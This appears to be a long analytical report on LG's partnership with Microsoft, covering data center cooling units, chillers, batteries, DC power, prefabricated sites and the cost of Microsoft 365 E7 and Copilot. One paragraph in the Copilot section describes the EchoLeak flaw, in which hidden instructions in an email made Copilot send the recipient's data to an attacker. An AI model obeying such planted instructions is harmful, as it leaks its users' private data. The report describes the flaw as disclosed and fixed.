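Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4.18 kilojoules, which is water's specific heat. If a CDU has to remove 2.5 megawatts of heat (2,500 kilojoules a second) and the water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the servers, the flow must be 2,500 ÷ (4.18 × 10), or about 60 kilograms a second. That is about 60 liters a second, enough to fill a bathtub in about three seconds. A mixture of water and glycol needs a few percent more flow because it holds slightly less heat per liter.

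Air has a specific heat of only about 1 kilojoule per kilogram per degree Celsius, so the same job would take 250 kilograms of air a second. At about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter, that is roughly 200 cubic meters a second, or about 3,500 times the volume of water needed.

Engineers can reduce the flow by letting the liquid warm up more. This allows smaller pumps and pipes, but the coolant leaves the chips hotter. For example, the American manufacturer nVent makes a 2-megawatt CDU that pumps 500 gallons a minute (about 32 liters a second), according to *nVent Google Project Deschutes 5.0 CDU, CX121 liquid cooling* (2026). At full load, its coolant must warm by about 15 °C.

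By the same formula, if a loop held 2,000 liters and the CDU stopped removing 2.5 megawatts of heat, the coolant would warm by about 0.3 °C every second, or 18 °C in a minute. Cooling systems have spare pumps and buffer tanks because a failure can become serious this quickly.

### How many racks can one unit serve?

Nvidia's current large system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one rack. Server makers give different figures for the power it uses. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* gives a range from about 190 to more than 230 kilowatts, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a maximum of 240 kilowatts.

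A 2.5-megawatt CDU can serve 11 racks at 227 kilowatts each, with almost no capacity to spare. It can serve 13 racks at 190 kilowatts each, but only 10 at 240.

Air is no longer practical for cooling these racks. One 227-kilowatt rack needs about 5.4 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C. To cool it with air at the same temperature rise, fans would have to push 19 cubic meters a second through a cabinet front of about 1.3 square meters, at a speed of about 14 meters a second, or 50 kilometers an hour. Nvidia has removed the fans from the computing trays, and its June 2026 datasheet describes the rack as 100% liquid-cooled.

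A hall whose Vera Rubin racks drew 100 megawatts would hold about 440 racks and need 40 CDUs running at full capacity. Operators also want spare CDUs so the servers can keep running while technicians repair one. One spare for every four running units would bring the total to 50, and a complete second set would bring it to 80.

The number is lower if the 100 megawatts must also cover everything else in the hall. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for each group of 16 racks and its supporting equipment. On that basis, 100 megawatts supports 320 racks, which need 30 CDUs, or 38 with one spare for every four in use. An order for one large hall could therefore include several dozen of LG's biggest approved units.

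### In-row and in-rack units

LG's 2.5-megawatt CDU is an in-row unit, which stands in or beside a row of racks and cools many of them. An in-rack unit is much smaller and fits inside a single rack. Supermicro's version is about 18 centimeters high and removes 100 or 250 kilowatts of heat, depending on the model. The 250-kilowatt model has just enough capacity for one Vera Rubin rack.

Nam reports that in-row units manage the heat of densely packed servers more effectively than in-rack units. The hall with 440 racks would need 40 large in-row units, whereas it would need 440 in-rack units, each with pumps, filters and controls for technicians to maintain. In-row units also leave more space in the racks for servers.

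The drawback is that one failure can affect 11 racks, or almost 800 GPUs at full load. In-row units also need more pipework between the CDU and the servers, and Voltgrid News notes that the pipes must avoid power and communications equipment. An operator adding a few racks to an existing hall may reasonably prefer in-rack units, because it can buy them one at a time. The in-row design makes more sense for the very large sites Microsoft is building.

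### Where air cooling and immersion fit

Air cooling remains useful for equipment that gives off less heat, such as storage, network switches and older servers. LG sells computer room air handlers, cabinets in which fans blow the room's air across coils carrying cold water. The same chillers can supply these coils and the CDUs. LG has proposed combining air and liquid cooling since at least April 2025, when it announced its first data center liquid-cooling products in *공기냉각부터 액체냉각까지 AI 데이터센터 열관리 솔루션 사업 본격 확대* (2025). These hybrid systems suit operators who want to put some AI servers into a building designed for air cooling.

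Immersion cooling replaces cold plates with a tank of fluid that does not conduct electricity. Technicians lower entire servers into the tank, and the fluid carries the heat to a heat exchanger. LG signed a memorandum on this technology in October 2025 with SK Enmove, a Korean lubricants company, and GRC, a Texas company that makes immersion tanks. Under the plan in LG Electronics' *LG, SK Enmove and GRC Sign MOU to Advance Liquid Immersion Cooling* (2025), SK Enmove would supply the fluid, GRC the tanks, and LG the CDUs, chillers and units that handle the building's water.

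Immersion is unlikely to matter much in the near-term talks with Microsoft. 2CRSi lists direct-to-chip liquid cooling, which uses cold plates, as a requirement for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Even if immersion became common, LG could still sell the machines that remove heat from the tanks.

### How chillers save electricity

Cooling is usually one of the largest uses of electricity in a data center after the servers, and the compressor uses much of the electricity that goes to cooling. LG's contract with AIR Control Concepts covers an air-cooled centrifugal chiller. "Air-cooled" means the chiller releases its heat through coils and fans, without evaporating water in a cooling tower. "Centrifugal" means its compressor uses a fast-spinning wheel to throw the refrigerant vapor outward and raise its pressure.

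LG uses magnetic bearings to reduce friction. A magnetic field holds the spinning shaft in place, so the compressor needs no oil. An electronic drive can slow the wheel when the weather is cool or the servers are less busy.

A chiller needs much less electricity when the water it supplies is warmer, because its compressor doesn't have to raise the temperature as far. The theoretical minimum is the heat removed multiplied by the temperature rise and divided by the starting temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Moving 2.5 megawatts of heat from 15 °C to 45 °C takes at least 2,500 × 30 ÷ 288, or about 260 kilowatts. Starting from 30 °C, the minimum is only about 125 kilowatts. Real chillers use considerably more than the minimum, but they also use less electricity when the water is warmer.

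When the outdoor air is cold enough, it can do some or all of the cooling without the compressor. Engineers call this free cooling, although the fans and pumps still use electricity. In waterside free cooling, the building's water gives up heat to the outdoor air before it reaches the chiller's refrigerant, often through an extra set of coils. LG uses the refrigerant, rather than the water, to carry the heat outdoors. In systems of this kind, the refrigerant vapor can travel to the cold outdoor coils and condense there with little or no compression. Ko's article calls the technology "refrigerant-free cooling", which wrongly suggests that it uses no refrigerant. The Korean term that 황 uses means free cooling *by* refrigerant.

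Ko says LG's internal simulations show that its method can use about 30% less energy over a year than waterside free cooling. A saving is plausible because LG's design can do without the extra coils, which make the fans work harder, and without the antifreeze that water in outdoor coils often needs. But the published claim omits the climate, server load and water temperature that LG assumed, and there is no known independent test.

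Those conditions could change the result considerably. In Singapore, the air is rarely cool enough for free cooling, so both types of chiller would run their compressors for most of the year. In a cold climate, the compressors in both might stay off for months. LG compared its chiller with another system that already uses free cooling, so the saving over a chiller without free cooling could be larger than 30%.

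The 30% cut also appears to apply to the energy used for cooling, which is a small part of a data center's total. Suppose the chillers in a hall with 100 megawatts of servers would otherwise draw 8 megawatts on average. A 30% cut would save 2.4 megawatts, or a little over 2% of the hall's consumption. That is still about 21 gigawatt-hours a year, so buyers would have good reason to ask LG to simulate their own sites.

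### Could warmer water make chillers unnecessary?

Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin racks to accept water at 45 °C. According to its datasheet, this allows operators to use dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. Dry coolers have no compressor and are much simpler than chillers.

The nVent unit can deliver coolant within 3 °C of the building's water temperature, so coolant at 45 °C requires building water at 42 °C or below. If a dry cooler can bring the water to within 7 °C of the outdoor temperature, it can cool the water enough on its own until the air reaches about 35 °C. Many places exceed that on only a few days a year, and some never do.

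This is a real risk for LG, because chillers are its most established data center product. But Nvidia's 45 °C is an upper limit, and operators may choose cooler water to leave a safety margin or to accommodate other companies' chips. Storage and network equipment may also need cooler air. Operators could also install chillers but run their compressors only on the hottest days.

Demand for chillers has held up so far. LG's 5-gigawatt contract with AIR came four months after the date on Nvidia's datasheet. But developers may have designed some of the buildings it covers for earlier chips, so the contract is weaker evidence of what operators will want for sites they start planning in 2027. LG is better protected against a fall in chiller demand than a company that makes only chillers, because a data center with dry coolers still needs CDUs.

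### What has Nvidia approved?

In July 2026, LG's 600-kilowatt CDU met more than 100 criteria covering cooling performance, reliability and failover (the ability to keep working when a part fails). LG Electronics says the unit controls temperature to within 0.25 °C, but that results may vary with operating conditions. LG tests the whole cooling chain, from a simulated chip load to the chiller, at a site in Pyeongtaek. The tests include sudden temperature changes and long periods at low load.

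LG's 1-megawatt unit followed in September. LG announced the DSX Ready approval of its 2.5-megawatt unit on 22 September, the day the Microsoft partnership became public in Seoul. Nvidia lists the 2.5-megawatt unit as "Large-Scale" in its online marketplace for AI data center equipment.

| LG's CDU | Nvidia's approval | Vera Rubin racks served, at 227 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 600 kilowatts | Met Nvidia's standards, July 2026 | 2 |
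| 1 megawatt | Met Nvidia's standards, September 2026 | 4 |
| 2.5 megawatts | DSX Ready, September 2026 | 11 |
| 4 megawatts | LG plans to seek approval | 17 |

Some reports give the capacity of the DSX Ready unit as 2.6 megawatts rather than 2.5, but they describe the same unit. LG's press release has 2.6 in its title and 2.5 in its web address. The difference matters little in practice because either figure exceeds the 2.3-megawatt Nvidia minimum that Nam reports and is enough for 11 racks at 227 kilowatts each. Voltgrid News labels all three approved units as DSX Ready in a chart, but the two smaller ones fall well below that minimum and most likely met a separate set of Nvidia standards.

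LG announced its "Preferred" partner status on 27 September. That status applies to the company, while the DSX Ready approval applies to one product. Operators can now consider LG's cooling from early in the design process, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia kiemelt partnere lett az LG az AI-adatközpontok hűtésében*.

The approvals are good evidence that LG's CDUs can work with Nvidia's servers, so a buyer has less to check. They are weaker evidence of how the units will perform after several years in a busy data center. LG did not say in its July announcement whether Nvidia's engineers ran the tests or reviewed LG's results.

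That distinction can matter. Nvidia's older DGX-Ready label, for data centers suitable for its servers, relies on self-reporting and never expires, according to the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization. DSX Ready is a different program and may well be stricter, but a careful buyer would still want to see the test data.

Other suppliers' equipment is also DSX Ready. Vertiv, one of the largest makers of data center equipment, has a qualifying 2.3-megawatt CDU, according to Gadgets Magazine's *VERTIV COOLCHIP CDU 2300 QUALIFIES AS NVIDIA DSX READY FOR AI FACTORIES* (2026). *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) also names the cooling company LiquidStack as a participant, while LG Energy Solution has approval for a battery system. Approved suppliers still have to compete on price, delivery time and service.

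### Where could LG fit into Microsoft's design?

Microsoft announced in December 2024 that every data center it had designed since that August would cool its servers without evaporating water. Builders fill a closed loop once, during construction, and the same water circulates between the servers and the chillers. Many older data centers rely partly on evaporation, which uses little electricity but a lot of water. Microsoft estimated that the change would save more than 125 million liters of water a year at each data center.

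Mechanical cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Microsoft said it would limit the extra electricity use by running the loops at higher temperatures and using efficient "economizing" chillers, meaning chillers with free cooling. LG's air-cooled chiller closely matches this description because it can use cold outdoor air to reduce the compressor's work. It also evaporates no water.

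Microsoft gave more detail in 2025 about two large AI sites, both called Fairwater. At the Wisconsin site, the closed loop serves more than 90% of the computing capacity, and 172 large fans cool the water. Outdoor air cools the remaining servers, with some water used on the hottest days. At the Atlanta site, Microsoft planned for about 140 kilowatts per rack and 1.36 megawatts per row. One of LG's 2.5-megawatt CDUs could remove the heat from 17 such racks, or nearly two rows. Both descriptions predate the Vera Rubin racks, so the figures for newer halls are probably higher.

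It is harder to judge whether Microsoft would want LG's CDUs, because large operators sometimes design their own. The nVent unit follows a specification that Google wrote and published, so several manufacturers can build the same machine. In 2023 Microsoft showed its own cooling design, a "sidekick" cabinet that sits beside the rack, works like a car radiator and lets liquid-cooled chips run in a hall built for air cooling. LG's large CDUs would not suit such a hall, because they need a building water supply.

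If Microsoft preferred its own CDU design, LG could still offer to manufacture it. LG's factories and prices would then matter more, and Nvidia's approval of its existing units would matter less. LG is less likely to sell cold plates directly to Microsoft, because they go inside the servers and the server maker normally chooses them. Huang writes that Nvidia's certification work with LG also covers cold plates, which could help LG sell to server makers.

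Chillers are the easiest of LG's products to fit into Microsoft's system. They connect to the building's water, so Microsoft could use them without changing its servers or coolant distribution units. They also do not need Nvidia's approval, which is useful because Microsoft runs its own AI chips as well as Nvidia's. Microsoft would mainly need to know how much heat the chillers remove at the water temperature it chooses, how much electricity they use in the local climate, and how soon LG can deliver them.

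## What would LG's power systems and prefabricated data centers add?

LG and Microsoft's agreement also covers power equipment and, in the medium to long term, prefabricated data centers. LG's batteries could keep servers running through a power cut and might help a site get a grid connection sooner. Prefabrication could shorten construction. The batteries are much further along. LG Energy Solution has working factories and a project with a hyperscaler, while LG's only announced large prefabricated site is planned for 2028.

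### What do the batteries do?

AI data centers use batteries in three places. A backup battery unit sits in or near a server rack and responds at once if the rack's supply fails. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) powers important equipment until the generators start or the grid recovers. A battery energy storage system (BESS) is much larger and usually stands outdoors, near the grid connection. LG Energy Solution showed products for all three at a trade fair in Munich in June 2026.

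A BESS can also smooth a site's power demand. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all calculate at once and then all pause to exchange results, so the site's power use can jump and fall many times a second. These swings can disturb the grid's frequency and shake the shafts of nearby generators. The battery charges when demand drops and discharges when it rises, which keeps the load on the grid steadier.

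*AI 데이터센터 전력 '밀리초 경쟁'⋯K배터리 3사, 저장 넘어 제어·안전* (황, 2026) describes a computer simulation by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, of power swings at 16 and 25.6 cycles a second. With an 800-megawatt battery system in the model, power and frequency varied less and the generator shafts vibrated less. The laboratory did not recommend 800 megawatts as a standard size.

The simulated battery was "grid-forming", meaning that it sets its own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's, as an ordinary battery system does. This helps a disturbed grid recover and lets a site run when it is cut off from the grid. It depends on software and on inverters, the electronics that turn the battery's direct current into alternating current, so a company that makes only cells can't offer it.

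Demand for batteries to smooth power swings may grow more slowly than AI computing. According to NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories*, the industry is reducing these swings inside the GPUs and racks, so the site's battery has to absorb only what remains.

Batteries could be more valuable in getting a site connected to the grid. New data centers can wait years for a connection because demand has outgrown the available power lines, substations and generation. Many utilities now offer faster connections to sites that can draw less power when the grid is busy, and a battery lets an operator do this without switching off servers.

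### How long could a battery carry a data center?

Each block of LG Energy Solution's JF2 AC Link battery system has a power of 2.5 megawatts, the rate at which it can deliver electricity, and an energy capacity of 5.1 megawatt-hours, the amount it can store, according to *Nvidia selects three BESS solutions for new AI facilities qualification programme* (Colthorpe, 2026).

Forty blocks could deliver 100 megawatts and would hold 204 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 100-megawatt data center for about two hours. The real time would be a little shorter because some energy is lost in conversion and operators rarely drain a battery completely. The different jobs at such a site need very different amounts of energy:

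| Job at a 100-megawatt site | Power needed | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth a load that alternates between 50 and 100 megawatts 16 times a second | 25 MW | 0.0002 MWh per swing |
| Carry the whole site for five minutes while generators start | 100 MW | 8.3 MWh |
| Reduce demand on the grid by 20 megawatts for four hours | 20 MW | 80 MWh |
| Carry the whole site for a day | 100 MW | 2,400 MWh |

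Two blocks would store enough energy for the five-minute outage, but they could deliver only 5 of the 100 megawatts needed. Smoothing takes almost no energy, but the inverters have to react within milliseconds. Covering a whole day would take about 470 blocks, so operators still need generators for long outages.

The jobs can also conflict. A battery that has just reduced the site's demand for four hours has 80 megawatt-hours less for an outage, and the operator then needs spare grid capacity to recharge it. A battery alone won't solve a local power shortage that lasts all day.

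### What do Nvidia's approval and LG's factories add?

Nvidia launched its DSX Ready program on 21 September 2026, the day Koo met Nadella. The first two product categories were coolant distribution units and batteries. The JF2 AC Link was one of three battery systems on the first list, alongside products from Hitachi Energy and Tesla.

Under Nvidia's *BESS Self-Qualification Guidelines* (2026), the battery manufacturer runs the tests and sends the results to Nvidia for review. The tests cover dips in grid voltage, rapid changes in load, and the switch to running without the grid. They don't cover the battery's size, chemistry or fire safety, which are the manufacturer's responsibility or fall under other rules. Nvidia also warns that a site can still be unstable even if the product passes.

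The approval is therefore good evidence that LG's inverters and controls respond properly, but a buyer such as Microsoft would still have to model its own site. Operating experience is also limited, since few batteries have done this work for long. Siemens and the storage company Fluence have also worked with Nvidia, and completed a battery design for Nvidia-based data centers in June, according to ESS News' *Siemens and Fluence complete NVIDIA battery framework for AI data centers* (2026).

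LG Energy Solution's factories may be a bigger advantage. The company plans to be able to make more than 50 gigawatt-hours of storage batteries a year in North America by the end of 2026, out of just over 60 worldwide. That would be enough for about 245 batteries like the one in the 100-megawatt example. It has five North American sites, and some of the capacity comes from converted electric-car battery lines:

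| Site | Status, according to LG Energy Solution in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Holland, Michigan | Producing since June 2025 |
| Windsor, Ontario | Operating since November 2025 |
| Spring Hill, Tennessee (joint venture with GM) | Mass production since the second quarter of 2026 |
| Lansing, Michigan | Operating since August 2026 |
| Jeffersonville, Ohio (joint venture with Honda) | Due to start in 2026 |

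Existing orders already take up some of this capacity. LG Energy Solution had orders for 140 gigawatt-hours at the end of 2025, nearly three years of output at 50 gigawatt-hours a year, although some deliveries run to 2030. Local production also helps American buyers qualify for tax credits. Colthorpe describes LG Energy Solution as one of the first companies with American-made systems, which is a safer claim than the company's own, that it is the only one making storage batteries in North America.

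LG's battery business has a named hyperscaler project, unlike its cooling business. LG Energy Solution will supply batteries for a large solar and storage project that Google is developing with the power company Cypress Creek Energy, according to *LG Energy Solution to supply batteries for Google's largest solar-storage project* (Ko, 2026). The deal shows that LG's batteries can meet the requirements of a project backed by a hyperscaler, although storing solar power is a different job from protecting servers. In July 2026, LG Energy Solution was also discussing direct sales of on-site batteries with some large technology companies, according to *LG엔솔 "BTM ESS, AI 데이터센터 투자와 연계해 수요 크게 확대"* (황, 2026). The article does not identify the companies, so Microsoft may or may not be one of them.

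LG's list of those in Redmond omits LG Energy Solution's chief executive, but that proves little. Nam's list of those at the August signing with Nvidia also omits him, yet LG's plans with Nvidia included LG Energy Solution's batteries, and the DSX Ready approval followed less than six weeks after the signing.

### Why distribute power as direct current?

The grid supplies alternating current (AC), but chips and batteries use direct current (DC). In a conventional data center, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) may convert AC to DC to charge its battery, then back to AC for distribution. The servers' power supplies convert it to DC again. Each conversion wastes some electricity as heat. A DC grid converts the power once, near where it enters the site, and distributes it as DC.

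If each conversion or change of voltage is 98% efficient, a site with four in a row has to draw about 108.4 megawatts to deliver 100 megawatts to its servers. With two, it draws about 104.1. The difference of roughly 4 megawatts could power more servers or reduce the grid connection the site needs.

Higher voltage also helps by lowering the current. A 227-kilowatt rack needs about 4,500 amps at 50 volts, but only about 280 at 800 volts. Lower current allows thinner cables and reduces the heat they give off. Huang writes that LG Energy Solution plans to work with Nvidia on 800-volt DC systems. These are less mature than the JF2 AC Link, which, as its name suggests, connects to AC.

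DC is also harder to switch off safely. Alternating current falls to zero many times a second, which helps a circuit breaker extinguish the electric arc that forms when it opens. DC has no such pauses, so it needs special breakers. Fewer suppliers and electricians also have experience with it. An operator with a proven AC design may decide the savings don't justify the change, at least until its servers require high-voltage DC.

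LG would also need outside companies to supply a complete power package, so "One LG" would be a slightly misleading name for it. LG developed its DC grid with LS Cable and LS Electric, and its data center plans with Nvidia rely on LS Group for power equipment.

### How does a prefabricated data center go together?

Engineers start with a standard design that divides the building into modules small enough to transport. One module might hold switchgear and batteries, another pumps and pipes, and a third the server racks. Factory workers install the equipment, check the pipes for leaks and test the electrical systems. They can use load banks, which are large electric heaters, in place of the servers.

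Meanwhile, builders prepare the foundations, drains and cable routes at the site. Cranes lift the modules into position, and technicians connect the pipes, power cables and control networks. They then test the whole system, because modules that worked separately in the factory can still fail once connected. The operator can add modules as demand grows.

Besides LG Electronics' container of pumps and valves, LG CNS has already developed an "AI Box", a container-sized unit that LG says holds all of a data center's operating components. Huang reports that LG Electronics is also working with Nvidia on prefabricated designs.

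### Does it nearly halve construction time?

Nam writes that prefabricated data centers are "known to cut setup time by nearly half", without giving a source or defining setup time. The claim is plausible for the building work, because the factory and the site can work in parallel. These invented but reasonable schedules show how:

| Stage | Conventional construction | Prefabricated construction |
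|---|---|---|
| Groundwork and building shell | Months 1–8 | Months 1–6 |
| Power and cooling systems | Months 9–15, on site | Months 1–6 in the factory, 7–9 on site |
| Final tests | Months 16–18 | Month 10 |

Prefabrication cuts construction from 18 months to 10, or by 44%. If design and permits add eight months in both cases, the totals are 26 and 18 months, and the saving falls to 31%. If the grid connection takes 36 months, both buildings must wait for it, and prefabrication saves no time unless on-site generation or batteries allow the data center to start operating sooner.

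Prefabrication can't speed up the delivery of chips either. It also doesn't remove the wait for transformers and other scarce equipment, because the factory has to buy them too. It helps most when an operator already has land, permits and power, and wants to repeat the same design many times. Microsoft builds on a large enough scale to do this.

Standard designs can also go out of date. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks use far more power than Microsoft planned for at its Atlanta site, so a factory would have to change the pipes and power supplies in any modules it had built for the older racks.

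### What has LG built or planned?

In November 2025 LG Electronics signed a memorandum of understanding with Flex, a contract manufacturer that also makes data center equipment, to jointly develop modular cooling systems. The systems would combine LG's chillers, coolant distribution units and air-cooling units with Flex's liquid cooling, power and IT products. LG Electronics' *LG Partners With Flex To Expand Global Gigawatt Data Center Business* (2025) gives no order volumes or launch date. Flex has the factories and power products to turn LG's cooling into a larger package. But the joint products will be part of Flex's platform, so LG could end up supplying components for another company's data center.

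On 4 September 2026, LG Uplus signed a memorandum with four Korean design and construction companies to create a standard model for prefabricated data centers of about 100 megawatts. The group had been working on this since April and had considered both new buildings and conversions of existing ones. GS Engineering & Construction will handle new construction, Xi C&A will handle conversions, the architecture firm Gansam will develop the standard design, and D&O CM will provide project management. LG Uplus will set the operating requirements and check the results.

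Reports differ on how complete the design is. *LG Uplus Launches PMDC Alliance to Improve AIDC Construction Efficiency* (Financial News, 2026) says the companies have already specified technical requirements for Korean conditions. *LG Uplus Accelerates Construction of AI Data Centers… Launches PMDC Alliance* (Lee, 2026) says they will do this under the memorandum. Either way, LG would have to adapt the model to other countries' building codes, climates and suppliers before Microsoft could use it widely.

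LG's data centers could show customers that its equipment works together. The Paju site will use LG Electronics' liquid cooling and chillers and LG Energy Solution's UPS batteries, according to Digital Today. In LG Uplus's own tests, the liquid cooling improved energy efficiency by about 24% compared with air cooling. A year or two of operating records from Paju would be more useful to a buyer than those tests, because the records would cover hot weather, equipment failures and changing workloads.

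For the first half of 2027, LG also plans a reference site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, where it will test the group's cooling, power and IT equipment. Nam writes that LG plans to "build" an 80-megawatt prefabricated data center in Cheonan, south of Seoul, in the first half of 2028, which could mean starting or finishing construction. If construction only starts in 2028, Microsoft may have to wait until 2029 to see how long LG takes to finish a large prefabricated site.

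## What will LG's office staff get from Microsoft?

In this part of the agreement, LG plans to buy Microsoft 365 E7 for its office staff. E7 combines the usual office programs with an AI assistant and tools for supervising AI agents. According to SAMexpert, a firm that advises companies on Microsoft licenses, it is the first new business edition above E5, which dates from December 2015. E7 went on sale on 1 May 2026, and Microsoft lists it at $99 per user per month with a one-year commitment.

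### What does the subscription contain?

Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* names four components:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | Provides Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, along with security and compliance tools |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answers questions, drafts and edits documents, and summarizes emails and meetings |
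| Microsoft Entra Suite | Checks who is signing in and controls which apps and networks they can reach |
| Agent 365 | Gives the IT department a register of the company's AI agents and ways to restrict them |

Most of LG's office workers presumably use Word and Excel already, so Copilot would be the main change for them. According to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026), it runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and normally picks one to suit the request. By November, its Chat function was available for quick questions and Cowork for longer jobs. Code, which builds small apps from a plain description, was due within weeks. Autopilot, an agent that can keep working on a project for days, had only begun to reach customers in Microsoft's early-access program.

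### How does an agent use company documents?

Suppose someone in LG's purchasing department asks Copilot to compare three suppliers' quotes. Copilot searches that person's emails, chats and files through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's programs to a company's data. It then sends the request and the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the comparison. The model does not need to be trained on information about LG, because Copilot supplies the relevant passages with each request.

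Cowork can do more. The same employee could ask it for a spreadsheet of the quotes, a recommendation and a draft reply to each supplier. The agent works through the steps, looking up information and using other programs. It runs on Microsoft's servers, so it can continue after the employee closes the laptop.

Microsoft says Copilot can read only what the user has permission to read. A purchasing employee who can't open the payroll files can't use Copilot to get salaries from them. This protection depends on LG setting permissions correctly. A confidential folder shared with the whole company by mistake might go unnoticed for years, but Copilot could find it in seconds. LG would therefore have to check a lot of old permissions before a large rollout.

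Correct permissions don't prevent every leak. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot pass the recipient's data to the attacker, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. But an agent still has to read text from outsiders, and some of that text may be written to mislead it.

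Agents that work independently also need their own identities. Autopilot has its own account, memory and workspace within the company, according to ZDNet Korea's report on the new Copilot. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how an IT department can give agents separate identities, limit what they can reach, revoke their access, and block a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it. Several of these controls were still in preview in November, so LG would be adopting parts of the system before Microsoft had finished them.

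### What would it cost?

LG has not said how many people would get E7. The following estimates assume three different numbers of office workers and use Microsoft's US list price, which comes to $1,188 per person per year:

| Office workers (assumed) | Yearly cost at list price | With a 15% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $24 million | $20 million |
| 50,000 | $59 million | $50 million |
| 100,000 | $119 million | $101 million |

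LG would probably pay less than the list price. Microsoft's published discounts of 10% to 15% run until the end of 2026 and apply to orders of fewer than 10,000 subscriptions. A larger customer would normally negotiate its own price. SAMexpert notes that Microsoft earlier cut the price of Copilot by as much as 40% but its use did not increase greatly, which suggests that LG has room to bargain.

LG's spending would increase by even less if its staff already have E5. The advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) calculates that E7 saves $15 per user a month, or 28%, on the three components it adds to E5. Those components would therefore cost about $54 separately and $39 in the bundle. Upgrading 50,000 people from E5 would add about $23 million a year.

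The E7 subscription includes Copilot's chat and its functions in the office programs, but Cowork, Code and Autopilot cost extra, depending on use. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) gives a price of one cent per "Copilot Credit". The number of credits charged depends on the model, the information retrieved, the tools used and the running time.

Copilot credits could end up costing LG more than the subscriptions. *Meter Made* (Shelton, 2026) describes a demonstration by Judson Althoff, the Microsoft executive who endorsed LG's cooling business in 2025. Althoff spent about two hours using Copilot to research a talk, write it, make the slides and build a 3D demonstration. The work used about 10,000 credits, or $100. If one in ten of 50,000 LG employees did the same every week, the credits would cost $26 million a year. If all 50,000 did it once a month, they would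 cost $60 million a year, about as much as the subscriptions.

Most office tasks are smaller than Althoff's, so these are high estimates. LG can also set spending limits, and Cowork stays off until an administrator enables it. Microsoft expects the cost of a task to fall as models become cheaper and Cowork gets better at choosing between them. But Shelton cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that the computing cost of each agent workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as the price per unit of text falls. Both forecasts could be right if companies give agents longer and harder jobs.

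### How does the cost compare with what LG hopes to sell?

At list price, subscriptions for 50,000 people would cost about 83 billion won a year. That is around 8% of the 1 trillion won that LG Electronics aims to earn from all its chiller customers in 2027.

The comparison is less favorable to LG when the cost is measured against *profit*. Its cooling division had an operating margin of nearly 7% in 2025. At that margin, LG would have to sell Microsoft about $850 million of equipment a year to make $59 million in operating profit. At the division's 4% margin in the third quarter of 2026, it would have to sell about $1.5 billion.

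LG doesn't need to recover the money this way, since the software may save enough staff time to cover its cost. The affiliates that pay for subscriptions may not be the ones that sell equipment, either. But by this calculation, an exchange of business between the two companies could favor Microsoft even if LG wins some fairly large orders.

The subscriptions probably wouldn't give LG much influence over Microsoft's choice of chillers. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so $59 million would be roughly 0.02% of it. LG also wouldn't be Microsoft's only large Copilot customer. In March 2026 Microsoft said the number of customers with more than 35,000 Copilot subscriptions had tripled in a year.

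### What does LG want from it, and what about its own AI?

According to 이, LG wants to establish a "way of working with AI" as part of becoming "AI-native", not just install new tools. That could mean deciding which jobs staff may hand to an agent, who checks the results and who pays for the credits. LG has not published rules on these points.

LG already has its own office assistants. In December 2024 LG AI Research officially launched ChatEXAONE for the group's employees. It uses LG's EXAONE models to answer questions about documents and the web, and to help with programming. In August 2025 LG CNS launched a:xink, which helps with email, calendars, meetings and translation. Microsoft's Copilot does most of the same things.

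LG hasn't explained how staff would divide their work between Copilot and EXAONE. Copilot's main advantage is that it works inside the programs staff already use to write documents and keep files. EXAONE gives LG more control, because LG can change the model and run it on its own computers. LG could sensibly use Copilot for routine office work and EXAONE for specialized research or data it doesn't want to send to an outside supplier. But running both would cost more, and staff might use whichever they found easier.

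The plan is a little awkward for LG's AI business. Lee reports that LG is developing K-EXAONE under a South Korean government program for "independent" AI models. In March 2026 LG also planned to present a system combining EXAONE, LG Uplus's business AI platform and chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI. Customers considering that system may ask why LG's own office workers need Copilot. LG could reasonably answer that a good language model doesn't replace Word, Excel and Outlook, and that many companies use several models.

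LG CNS might even benefit, because Microsoft encourages IT services companies to sell help with E7. This help includes a two-to-six-week project to list a customer's agents and set rules for them, followed by continuous monitoring. LG CNS could do this work for the other LG affiliates and then offer it to outside clients. It would also be useful if Agent 365 could supervise agents built on EXAONE. Microsoft is extending Agent 365 to agents from Google, Salesforce, SAP and others, but its November list of platforms included none from LG.

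### Do tools like Copilot make office workers more productive?

The best recent studies provide consistent evidence that Copilot can save some time, but much less evidence that companies get more work done as a result.

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), by the UK's Government Digital Service, reported one of the most favorable results. About 20,000 civil servants had access to Copilot for three months in late 2024, and users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without a tool, and they may forget the time they spent correcting its mistakes.

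The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial with 1,000 licenses from October to December 2024. Its evaluation, also published in 2025, found no robust evidence that time savings improved productivity. Users liked Copilot, and it helped them with written summaries and emails. But in observed tasks, people using it made slides faster but to a lower standard, and their Excel analysis was slower and worse. The department collected only limited data on productivity, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect.

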